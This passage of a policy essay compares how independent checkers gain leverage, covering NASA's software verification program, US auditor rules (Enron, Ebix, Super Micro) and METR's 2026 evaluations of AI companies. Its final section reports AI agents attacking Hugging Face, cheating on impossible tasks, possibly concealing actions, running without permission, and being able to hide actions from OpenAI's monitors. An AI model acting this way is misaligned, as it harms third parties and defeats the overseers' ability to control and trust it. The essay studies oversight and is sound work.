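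The project manager must respond to every issue and risk that the program submits and track each one until it is closed, but the rule sets no deadline. Assurance staff confirm that the manager has replied. The standard lets the manager delegate assurance tasks within the project, so some of the people checking the replies may work for the manager.

The manager could fix the gyro software or accept the fault and record why, with the technical authorities' agreement if the fault threatens safety or the mission. The standard also requires the IV&V team to "ensure that the identified defects and issues are addressed by the project", but it gives the team no power to compel a fix. A manager could argue that accepting the fault in writing counts as addressing it.

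If the analyst still thought the satellite should not fly with the fault, the director in Fairmont could take the matter to the safety chief. The chief outranks the project's technical authority and could use the emergency power to suspend the work. The manager could meanwhile argue the other side through the program's own chain of command. NASA's formal dissent procedure would offer a second route.

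These steps give software checkers more recourse than most outside testers of AI models have, because the project must reply and the checkers report to a senior official outside it. But the route works best for a fault that obviously affects safety. Many moderate defects, each tolerable alone, could leave the software in poor condition without giving the director a single issue worth taking to headquarters.

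### What the money buys

The 2014 audit is the most detailed public account of the program's costs. In fiscal 2013 the program spent $37.5 million, of which $25.2 million went to checking software and $12.3 million to the facility and running the program.

Part of the second figure was hard to defend. NASA paid $3.41 million that year to run the building in Fairmont, where its staff occupied 20,297 square feet, and $556,128 to rent 27,293 square feet in a private office building nearby. That is about $168 a square foot for the first building and $20 for the second, though the $3.41 million also covered services such as phones and supplies. In 2010 NASA had paid $993,000, including a consultant's fee, to replace the roof of the first building, which it did not own.

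The auditors estimated that leaving the building could save up to $9.7 million over four years. At roughly $2 million a project, the savings would have paid for about one more project each year. NASA agreed to study the options. The university had no interest in negotiating lower costs, and one of its officials said that the facility cost the university nothing and brought it no benefit.

There is much less published evidence about what the checking achieves. NASA says the program has worked on about 80 missions and projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope, but this measures activity rather than results. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is*, a profile of program engineer Fletcher Newell, reports that in his first year he identified more than 70 issues "with clear mission impact" in Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon, and later in SR-1 Freedom,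 a nuclear-powered spacecraft. The figure comes from an account of the award he won for the work, and it does not show how many of the issues the projects fixed or how many their own engineers would have found anyway.

Neither of the Inspector General's audits set out to answer those questions. The 2003 audit looked at how NASA decided which projects needed checking, and the 2014 audit looked at how the program used its money. A useful test would compare in-flight faults on missions with and without IV&V. The comparison would be difficult because NASA sends its riskiest software to Fairmont, so checked missions could have more faults even if the checking worked well.

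### Does central funding protect the checkers?

The main argument for central funding, which GAO made in 1990, is that safety staff should not depend for money on the programs they oversee. On TDRS-K, the managers who paid for their own extra checking were conscientious, but they controlled the budget and could have stopped the work at any time.

Central funding can also go to the projects with the greatest risk. If each project paid for its own checking, a well-funded project with simple software could buy plenty while a poorly funded one with dangerous software bought none. Project managers also have less reason to resist checking they don't pay for, although answering the findings still takes staff time.

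The argument against funding the program from a single budget is that one cut can shrink the whole program. For fiscal 2014 the administration asked for about a fifth less than Congress provided, and it planned to request $31 million a year through 2018. Under the audit's projections, total funding would drop by 21% between 2014 and 2018, but spending on checking software would drop by 29%, from $25.5 million to $18 million, because the cost of the facility and program operations would hardly change. By 2018 those costs would make up 42% of the budget. These were plans, and Congress could again provide more than NASA asked for.

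If project managers paid for IV&V, each could cut only the checking on their own project. A central budget protects each analysis from the manager it might embarrass, but it leaves the whole program open to cuts by officials who may never have read a finding. A single memorandum removed most of the staff of the Pentagon's testing office, while the law still protected the office's individual reports.

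A separate budget is also easier for legislators to defend, and Congress restored the money in fiscal 2014 by setting a minimum in law. Basing the program in one state helps too, because that state's representatives have an interest in keeping it open. But they may care about the building as much as the software, and the $82.8 million in running costs suggests that this kind of support can be expensive.

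By 2026 the most visible change in the program's position was in its staffing. In May 2014, 224 of the 273 people working for it were contractors and only 44 were civil servants. On August 10, 2026, NASA swore in Newell and 48 colleagues as civil servants, under a directive to bring critical jobs into the agency. This protects the program if a contract ends suddenly, as happened to the Pentagon's testers, who lost access to their data. But permanent salaries are a fixed cost, and if the budget shrinks, the remaining contractors will probably go first. Some of the program's support still rests on short agreements, such as the one-year contract announced by TMC Technologies, which supplies engineering tools and analysis.

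The other objection to central funding is that it separates the checkers from the project. Someone on the project's payroll sits in its meetings and hears about design changes, while a team in West Virginia may find out weeks later. NASA addresses this by requiring projects to give the program their source code and data. The program's analysts also take part in project reviews and should be in continuing technical meetings. In 2014, 22 of its contractors worked at NASA's other centers. Distance can still delay findings, as the Air Force told the National Academies, but moving the budget to the project would not bring the team closer, since either the project or NASA could fund a team nearby or far away.

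Working closely with projects can make analysts less willing to criticize them, and central funding reduces this risk without removing it. NASA describes the program as "partnering with missions", and Wes Deadrick, its director, speaks of the projects as customers. The projects no longer pay for the program's work, but they can still make an analyst's job pleasant or miserable, and a directorate head who finds the program useful can send it more projects. An analyst who wants to stay welcome may raise fewer marginal issues or describe them more gently.

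## Company auditors, audit committees and the duty to disclose disagreements

Each American company hires and pays the firm that audits it, so auditors lack the central funding that protects NASA's software checkers. The auditor gives investors a written opinion on whether the company's financial statements are fair. Management prepares the statements, and the auditor can neither rewrite them nor stop the company from doing business.

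Auditors still have more leverage than most advisory evaluators, because a public company has to file audited accounts and so needs an auditor's opinion. But a company that dislikes one firm's judgement can look for another. US law tries to limit this by controlling who in the company can replace the auditor and who must be told.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Before 2002, managers usually chose the auditor in practice, and boards and shareholders often just approved the choice. Managers also negotiated the fee and could drop the firm. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. An Andersen partner who pressed Enron too hard put both payments at risk.

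Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron work.

Enron had an audit committee, chaired by an accounting professor and former business school dean. According to a 2002 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Enron's auditor, Andersen, told the committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high risk. No director asked for a second opinion or a more cautious approach. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for previous years by more than $500 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

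Management's control over the auditor explains what happened to Bass, but not the committee's inaction in 1999. Congress could change who hired the auditor more easily than it could make directors ask questions.

### Who hires the auditor now

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, now part of the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, makes a company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting fees from the company, and the company must give the committee the money it needs for the auditor and for its own advisers. The committee must also have a way for employees to submit accounting complaints anonymously.

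The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, put section 301 into effect through its Rule 10A-3. The rule requires stock exchanges to refuse to list companies that do not comply. It therefore does not cover public companies whose shares are not listed on an exchange, many of which are small.

The fee still comes from the company, so an auditor is not financially independent in IEEE's sense. Sarbanes-Oxley reduced the money at stake by banning auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, such as bookkeeping, and by requiring the audit committee to approve any others in advance.

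Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the committee, before issuing an opinion, which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management and which one it prefers, so directors can see when management chose differently. The auditor must also pass on important written communications with management. The SEC has cited the management letter, which lists problems the auditor found, and the schedule of errors that management did not correct, according to Lorman's *PCAOB Standing Advisory Group Discusses Auditor Communications and Audit Commitees*. Because directors receive these documents directly, it is harder for a manager to soften a warning by summarizing it, as happened to the engineers' analysis of Columbia.

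Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. The PCAOB's *AS 1301* adds detail to section 204. The auditor must tell the audit committee about disagreements with management that could be significant to the accounts or the opinion, even if they were later settled, and about serious difficulties, such as managers delaying or withholding information. The auditor must also report any concern about management consulting other accountants on an important question, which can alert the committee to a search for a more lenient firm. The PCAOB adopted the standard in August 2012 under an earlier number (SEC, 2012).

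The PCAOB's *Audit Committee Communications* reports that PCAOB staff still find "a large number of deficiencies" in what auditors tell audit committees. These could range from missing paperwork to a withheld disagreement, so the phrase is weak evidence of how often directors miss something important.

Section 303 forbids officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. When the SEC wrote the detailed rule, it gave examples of improper pressure, including threatening to cancel the auditor's contracts and trying to have a partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. Enron's complaint about Bass would at least have raised the question of improper pressure. Only the SEC, not shareholders, can bring a civil case under section 303.

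### When an auditor leaves

A company that changes its auditor must announce it on Form 8-K, which is used to report important events between regular reports. Securities Lawyer 101 notes that the announcement, made under Item 4.01, is due within four business days of the resignation or dismissal. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, sets out what the announcement must contain.

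The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed, and whether the audit committee or board approved the change. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, the company must also disclose whether either of the last two years' audit opinions was adverse or qualified, or included a "going concern" paragraph, in which the auditor expresses doubt that the company can survive the coming year.

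Item 304 also covers disagreements about accounting principles, disclosure in the accounts, or the scope and procedure of the audit, if they were serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned them in its report had the company not satisfied it. The company must disclose both resolved and unresolved disagreements. According to SEC staff guidance, the duty covers the last two fiscal years and the period since, up to the day the auditor leaves.

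Item 304 uses the term "reportable events" for problems where the auditor lost confidence without a disagreement. One example is an auditor's warning that the company lacks the internal controls it needs for reliable accounts. Another is information that has left the auditor unable to rely on management's statements, or unwilling to be associated with the accounts.

Under Item 4.01, the company must then ask the auditor for a letter, addressed to the SEC, stating whether it agrees with the company's account. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that, according to SEC guidance. The company should request the letter in time to file it within ten business days of the 8-K, and must file it within two business days of receiving it. Investors can then read both accounts, although the company's may be the only one available for up to two weeks.

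Most such letters are routine. For example, when Surfside Acquisition changed auditors in September 2025, Grassi & Co. (2025) wrote that it agreed with the company's statements about the firm and could not judge the others.

The rule does not require the company to explain why it dismissed an auditor if none of the listed matters applies. A chief financial officer who expects an argument over next year's accounts could recommend replacing the auditor now, and the filing would contain nothing about the expected argument.

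### Ebix and RSM

Ebix, an American company that sold software to insurers and ran a payments business in India, lost its auditor, RSM, in February 2021. RSM had audited one year's accounts and was working on the next.

RSM spoke by telephone with the chairman of the audit committee, then sent a resignation letter dated February 15. According to Ebix's *Changes in Registrant’s Certifying Accountant* (2021), RSM wrote that it had been "unable, despite repeated inquiries, to obtain sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to judge the business purpose of some large, unusual transactions in the last quarter of 2020. The transactions involved the company's gift card business in India. RSM did not allege fraud in that passage.

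Ebix filed its 8-K on February 19, the last of the four business days allowed. The same day, it issued a press release titled "Ebix Shares Strong Business Outlook and Discusses Recent Events". In it, Ebix (2021) pointed out that the gift card business had earned less than $1.4 million in operating income that year, and disputed some of RSM's statements. The board had hired outside lawyers to investigate, with help from accounting experts.

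RSM replied in a letter to the SEC that it agreed with the first three paragraphs of Ebix's 8-K (RSM, 2021). It accepted one sentence in the section on disagreements and disputed some of the rest. RSM added that Ebix had not asked it to comment on the press release and that it was not doing so.

The letter gave investors the view of an auditor who had seen the books, alongside the company's own. But the rules let the auditor respond only to the 8-K, and a company can put its most optimistic claims in a press release, where nobody has to contradict them. Nobody had to decide which side was right, either. The law firm Perkins Coie advises clients that SEC staff may help interpret accounting rules but are very unlikely to settle a dispute between a company and its auditor.

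Ebix hired KG Somani, an Indian firm, and published its results about three months late, according to FXC Intelligence's *Ebix*. A new auditor has to ask the old one about disagreements with management before accepting the work, so KG Somani should have known about those between Ebix and RSM, the previous auditor. Hindenburg Research, which profits when the shares of companies it criticises fall, later claimed in its own *Ebix* that the unusual transactions seemed to have increased after RSM left. Ebix filed for bankruptcy in December 2023 after failing to repay its lenders, but that doesn't show whether RSM's suspicions were justified.

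### When the auditor suspects a crime

RSM's route to the public was the company's own filing. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, provides a separate route to the SEC for illegal acts, which could apply if an auditor finds payments that look like bribes.

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act has probably occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines.

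2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor informs managers at the appropriate level "as soon as practicable" and makes sure that the audit committee knows.

3. The auditor waits to see whether the company acts. If the bribes have a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not dealt with them properly and the board has not made them do so, the auditor considers the consequences for its own work. If the inaction would probably lead it to resign or to give a non-standard opinion, it must report directly to the full board.

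4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.

5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must either resign or send the SEC its own report. An auditor who resigns still has to send the report, and in both cases it has one more business day, according to the U.S. Code.

If the board received the report on a Monday, the company would have to tell the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If it didn't, the auditor would have to send the SEC its report by the end of Wednesday. The auditor is protected from private lawsuits over what it writes in the report.

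Section 10A requires the auditor to take a problem to someone above the people who pay it, which is a stronger obligation than any outside evaluator in the earlier sections has. NASA's engineers may appeal to the Administrator but don't have to, and the Pentagon's testing director reports on every major weapon, whether or not anything is wrong.

The early steps are much looser. They have no deadline in days, and they depend on the auditor's opinion that an act was probably illegal and that the company's response was inadequate. An auditor who prefers to avoid a confrontation can keep gathering facts. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in December 2001 that on November 2 the firm had warned Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts. The SEC had already opened its own inquiry before that warning.

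These reports go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, and the SEC treats them as confidential, like its investigative records. The report does not replace the letter that the auditor writes when it leaves, according to FindLaw, so an auditor that resigns over an illegal act may have to write both.

Section 10A places its duties on the audit firm, and an accountant there who thinks the firm is ignoring a crime has less help. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, but the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* bars an award to anyone who learned the information by auditing the company, if reporting it would go against section 10A. The bar keeps auditors from earning an award by skipping the steps above, though it could also discourage a junior auditor from reporting when the firm's partners have stopped at the second step. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley's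 protection against retaliation covers employees of a public company's contractors, which would include its accountants.

### An auditor who no longer trusts the audit committee

The Sarbanes-Oxley rules assume that the audit committee is independent of management. The auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, resigned in October 2024 partly because it doubted that the company's audit committee was independent.

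In late July 2024, during its first audit of Super Micro Computer, Ernst & Young (EY) told the audit committee it had concerns about governance, transparency and financial controls. According to Super Micro's *Form 10-Q*, the board added a director and set up a special committee to investigate, with help from a law firm and forensic accountants. One of the special committee's tasks was to find out whether the audit committee was independent enough to oversee financial reporting.

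The special committee gave EY its interim findings on October 2. EY said what it learned from the review raised questions about whether the company showed a commitment to integrity and ethical values, according to the company filing quoted in Saleem's *NVIDIA's Major Customer*. EY resigned on October 24. Its letter said it could no longer "rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and was unwilling to be associated with management's accounts, wording close to one of the reportable events in Item 304.

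Super Micro disclosed the resignation on October 30, again on the last permitted day. The company objected that EY had left with many audit procedures unfinished and before the special committee had completed its work. The special committee reported in December that it found no substantial concerns about the integrity of management or the audit committee, and that the facts it examined did not support EY's conclusions. BDO replaced EY and completed the audit. On February 25, 2025, the last day of an extension from the Nasdaq exchange, the company filed its overdue reports without restating any earlier accounts (Supermicro, 2025).

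A second large firm audited the same year and signed off on the accounts, which is evidence against the worst reading of EY's letter. The special committee's conclusion is weaker evidence because the board that EY distrusted had appointed the committee. EY had also complained about internal controls, and Super Micro's annual report partly supported that complaint by acknowledging material weaknesses in them.

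At the time, EY could tell investors of its doubts only by resigning. It never issued an opinion on Super Micro's accounts, and if it had stayed, investors might not have learned of them until it issued an opinion months later. When the audit committee itself is in question, the auditor can turn to the full board under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the board may have the same problem. The auditor can go to the SEC under section 10A only if it suspects an illegal act, and a poor ethical tone at the top may not qualify as one.

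### What the departure costs the company

Super Micro's shares fell 33% on the day its auditor's resignation was announced, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, and another 16% the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Shares Turn Negative for 2024 After Auditor Resignation* (2024). The combined fall was about 44%. Ebix's shares fell 54% in two days, according to The Motley Fool (2021), and then gained 31.4% in March, after the company found a new auditor and set a date for its results.

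Both cases are more dramatic than what usually happens, which is why people remember them. Both companies also had other bad news around the same time. Ebix had published a forecast instead of the results investors expected. Hindenburg had published accusations against Super Micro in August, and the Justice Department was reportedly investigating. Super Micro's shares may have fallen partly because EY's letter made those older claims more believable.

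Susan Shu found in a 2000 study of auditor resignations that auditors tended to leave clients whose risk of lawsuits had risen, and that share prices reacted negatively to the news. Investors usually read much less into a routine dismissal, because companies also change auditors over fees or after a merger.

An auditor has strong leverage in private because a manager who overrides a warning risks a public resignation, which could cut the share price by a third or more. This threat works best against a company whose share price is still high. But the fall would also hurt shareholders who had nothing to do with the accounts, so a conscientious auditor may hesitate to resign.

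An AI company that stops working with an outside evaluator rarely has to tell anyone, though new state laws on AI audits may designate a recipient for some findings. If the company had to file a notice within four days and attach a letter from the evaluator, the evaluator would gain some of the leverage that company auditors have. It would gain less at a private company, because investors there can't quickly sell their shares.

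### Did audit committees change anything?

In a 2003 paper, Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal studied companies whose auditors had issued a new going-concern warning before Sarbanes-Oxley. Managers hate these warnings because they can frighten lenders. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards if their audit committees had more independent directors, had more experience of corporate governance and owned fewer of the company's shares. This supports Congress's choice, because it suggests that an independent committee can protect an auditor who brings bad news. But companies with independent committees may also have had more reasonable managers, who would have kept the auditor anyway.

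In interviews that Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright published in 2002, auditors described audit committees as mostly weak. For a second study, published in 2010, the same researchers interviewed 30 experienced auditors at three of the four largest firms. These auditors described committees as much more active, knowledgeable and powerful, but many still saw management as a main influence on decisions to hire or drop an auditor. The sample is small, and auditors have an interest in saying that they have become more independent. Their statements about management's influence are more credible because they had no such reason to make them.

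In a 2015 paper based on company records, Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues found that even after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies were more likely to pick audit firms with which their executives already had ties. An audit committee often relies on the chief financial officer to run the search for an auditor and report on the current one's performance, so it can make the formal choice from a list that management drew up.

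Audit committees seem to have made it harder for managers to punish auditors and easier for auditors to be heard, though managers still have a good deal of influence over which auditors are chosen. This is a real improvement on Bass's position. Nobody can cleanly measure the committees' effect, because PCAOB inspections, stricter rules on services and the memory of Andersen's collapse also changed auditors' behaviour in the same few years.

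### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Early studies found little sign that changing auditors helped a company. In a 1982 paper, Chee Chow and Steven Rice found that companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, in which the auditor signs the accounts only with reservations. Companies that changed did not seem to get a clean opinion next time any more often than those that kept the same auditor.

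Comparing companies that switched auditors with companies that kept theirs can hide the effect of switching, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose companies in trouble would get a bad opinion 70% of the time from their present auditor and 55% of the time from a lenient new one, so they switch. Healthy companies keep their auditors and get a bad opinion 10% of the time. The companies that switched still get more bad opinions than those that stayed, 55% against 10%, even though switching cut their own rate by 15 points.

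In a 2000 study of listed British companies, Clive Lennox built a statistical model of auditors' opinions and used it to estimate what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching auditors. He found that companies would have received bad opinions more often, which suggests that they were successfully shopping for favourable ones. This conclusion depends on the model, because companies may switch for reasons that do not appear in the data, such as a quarrel over service. Nathan Newton and colleagues applied the same approach to American companies in a 2016 paper and found signs of successful shopping for clean opinions on internal controls, especially where more audit firms competed for clients.

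The disclosure rules are supposed to make it embarrassing for a company to replace its auditor over a disagreement. Ceres, an agricultural biotechnology company, replaced KPMG after the auditor had expressed doubt about the company's survival in both the 2014 and 2015 accounts. The accounting blog Going Concern complained that Ceres disagreed with KPMG's conclusion and that none of this appeared in the 8-K. The blog may have meant that the motive was missing, since the rules call for disclosure of the going-concern opinions themselves. A company that let its auditor publish its doubts and then dropped the firm can argue that there was no disagreement in Item 304's sense.

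Inspections instead aim to reduce the number of lenient audit firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the public-company market after Sarbanes-Oxley. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor, which suggests that the firms that left had been more lenient. Some lenient firms remained, however. In May 2024 the SEC shut down the public-company work of BF Borgers, accusing it of failings that affected more than 1,500 filings. SEC staff then had to tell many companies how to report the loss of their auditor, allowing them to leave out the auditor's letter and explain that the firm could no longer practise before the SEC (SEC, 2024).

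### Deterrence or evasion?

Auditors have made little use of section 10A. GAO reported in 2003 that the SEC had received 29 section 10A reports between the law's start and May of that year, about four a year from an industry that audited more than 10,000 public companies annually. The count is old and mostly predates Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies also rarely disclose disagreements when they change auditors, and the typical filing states that there were none.

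Defenders of the rules can explain the low number of reports without supposing that anyone broke the rules. Under Section 10A, a report goes to the SEC only after management and the board have both refused to act, and few boards would refuse after the auditor warned them of this. The threat of a report may therefore be enough to get the problem fixed. The prospect of an Item 304 disclosure could work the same way in an accounting dispute. On this view, 29 reports is about what a working threat would produce.

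The other explanation is that auditors and companies avoid the events that trigger a report. An auditor can decide that an act was probably legal or that the company's response was good enough, or it can resign and give a vaguer reason. A company can settle an argument by changing auditors before anyone calls it a "disagreement". Both sides gain from a quiet parting, since the company avoids a fall in its share price and the auditor avoids a lawsuit and a reputation for embarrassing clients.

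The record of the years GAO covered suggests that auditors evaded their duty to report, or at least failed to notice problems. In a separate report, GAO counted 919 announcements of restated accounts by 845 companies between January 1997 and June 2002. Most restatements correct mistakes or aggressive accounting rather than crimes, so auditors would not have been expected to send the SEC 919 reports. But Enron and WorldCom, two of the largest accounting frauds in American history, also fell in that period, and no timely report by the auditor alerted the SEC to either. If the threat of a report had deterred fraud well, there should have been fewer such cases, and if auditors had reported honestly, the SEC should have received more reports.

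Evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley era is more limited. The PCAOB is best placed to settle the question because its inspectors can read the audit files and see which disagreements the auditor described to the committee. Comparing those with the 8-Ks filed when auditors left would show how many disagreements companies disclosed and how many they left out. If companies left out most of them, the rule would need to cover more cases, for example by requiring companies to give the reason for every change of auditor.

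### The rules and the PCAOB in 2026

The audit committee provisions and section 10A are in statute, so only Congress can remove them, and it has not done so. The PCAOB is less protected. Fees on public companies and brokers fund it, so the audit firms don't control its money, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC can also dismiss the members at will.

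In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The provision did not pass the Senate, so the PCAOB remained a separate body and AS 1301 still applies. In July 2025 the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the SEC's request. A board that can lose its chair this way will probably think harder before adopting a standard that the SEC's leaders dislike.

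One such standard, proposed by the PCAOB in June 2023, would have required auditors to do more to identify, evaluate and report signs that a client had broken laws or regulations, including fraud. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the large audit firms, supported modernising the standards but objected that the proposal expanded auditors' responsibilities. The objection was reasonable, since accountants are not lawyers and could spend a great deal of clients' money looking for breaches of rules they do not know well. The firms also had an interest in limiting what they could later be blamed for missing. The PCAOB had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2024, so the section 10A procedure still starts only when an auditor comes across a sign of trouble during an ordinary audit.

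## METR's reports on AI companies and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has to negotiate with each company what it may publish and when, whereas an auditor who quits a listed company writes a letter that goes into a public file by a fixed deadline. In 2026 METR reported on three examinations, each on different terms. In the spring it assessed how four companies used AI agents internally and found that the agents could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale. In the summer it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Over much of the same period, it tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found that agents could have hidden some of their actions from it.

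### Four private reports and a public one

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning text, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four.

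METR did not tie this exercise to any product launch, and it tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. This timing makes sense because agents can cause harm inside a company before the public uses them. It also means that no release decision had to wait for the report.

The companies had no veto over the public report. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. This time, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication only to notify them, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

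A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. A listed company, by contrast, cannot part with its auditor without public notice.

METR was unusually frank about how these relationships affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but the worry is that the doubtful cases all went in the companies' favour.

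METR's report begins with a statement that the text notes wherever the companies removed information important to the report's conclusions. METR decided what was important and acknowledged that this was subjective. The report does not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

### Six days at OpenAI

The terms for the Hugging Face investigation were tighter. On July 29 OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They included which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the hacking benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their misbehaviour.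 The answer could shift some blame from the models to the benchmark, but the question was fair because the agents that started cheating had usually received impossible tasks.

The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them.

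Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

METR's drafts led to the extra days. On August 3 METR sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data, saying it could also proceed with what it had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the quicker course. In its August 7 draft, METR wrote that the roughly 285 agent transcripts it had received probably contained a minority of the relevant activity. In a random sample of messages that agents had left for one another, 15 concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent responsible for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the share at roughly 30%, and on August 12 invited the team back to look at a fuller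 set. With about 1,200 further transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

OpenAI may have given METR data it had not provided on request because METR was about to report the missing data as a limitation. Another possibility is that OpenAI's own investigation was still running and had collected more by then. Either way, OpenAI could have refused and let METR publish without the data.

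OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It sent back redactions on August 12, 20 and 24, and METR published on August 26. METR's private report had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim extracts, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The company's comments also led METR to change the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Readers are less likely to notice changes of emphasis and tone than a blacked-out line. METR wrote that, while drafting, it knew a company might not invite outsiders in after the next incident, and that this had affected its judgement calls, but it stood by its conclusions.

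OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read several drafts of METR's report, but METR had not seen OpenAI's. RSM could respond to only part of what Ebix published about RSM's resignation, but unlike METR, it had the company's filing when it wrote to the SEC.

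Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI did have this control, but "in any sense" goes too far, because METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and listed what it had been unable to examine. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much to discount the report.

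### No fee, but free computing

As usual, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which it can afford to do because it has other funding. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline.

METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to read transcripts that were far too long for three people. By the last visit, OpenAI also let the team use the models ten times as fast as on the first. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. Under IEEE's definition of technical independence, checkers should test shared tools of this kind first. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and that their work was hard to spot-check.

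A company cannot punish an evaluator by withdrawing its fee if the evaluator refuses one. But METR most needs access to OpenAI's unreleased models, records and staff, and the company can withhold that access next time.

### The monitoring review

The review of OpenAI's monitoring system ran from July 21 to August 11, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

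OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI again had the right to redact, but unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether the missing material would have changed its meaning.

METR and Redwood said they had never intended the pilot to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report. A detailed account of how agents could escape monitoring might help a person or an agent to do it. That justifies withholding the method, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that OpenAI had removed something. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

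OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR had not evaluated those claims, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. At NASA, by comparison, assurance staff must confirm that a project manager has responded to each finding from the software checkers.

Of the three exercises, METR had the most access in the monitoring review, where it could read the code, and it published the least detail about that review. Three exercises are too few to establish a pattern, but one would not be surprising, since a company that shows an evaluator more secrets has more reason to control what the evaluator publishes.

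### What OpenAI's standard contract allows

OpenAI had described its usual terms the previous year in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which included extracts from its contracts with assessors. The company reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one clause, an assessor may use its results for research if OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand. The extract does not state on what grounds OpenAI may refuse or how soon it must answer. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that is not yet publicly available, the assessor's own work based on that model, and the terms of the agreement.

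An assessor who finds a danger in an unreleased model therefore cannot warn the public before the launch unless the company agrees. The Frontier Risk Report improved on the standard terms because the companies controlled only their own non-public facts. The Hugging Face agreement made a smaller improvement by guaranteeing that METR could describe those terms.

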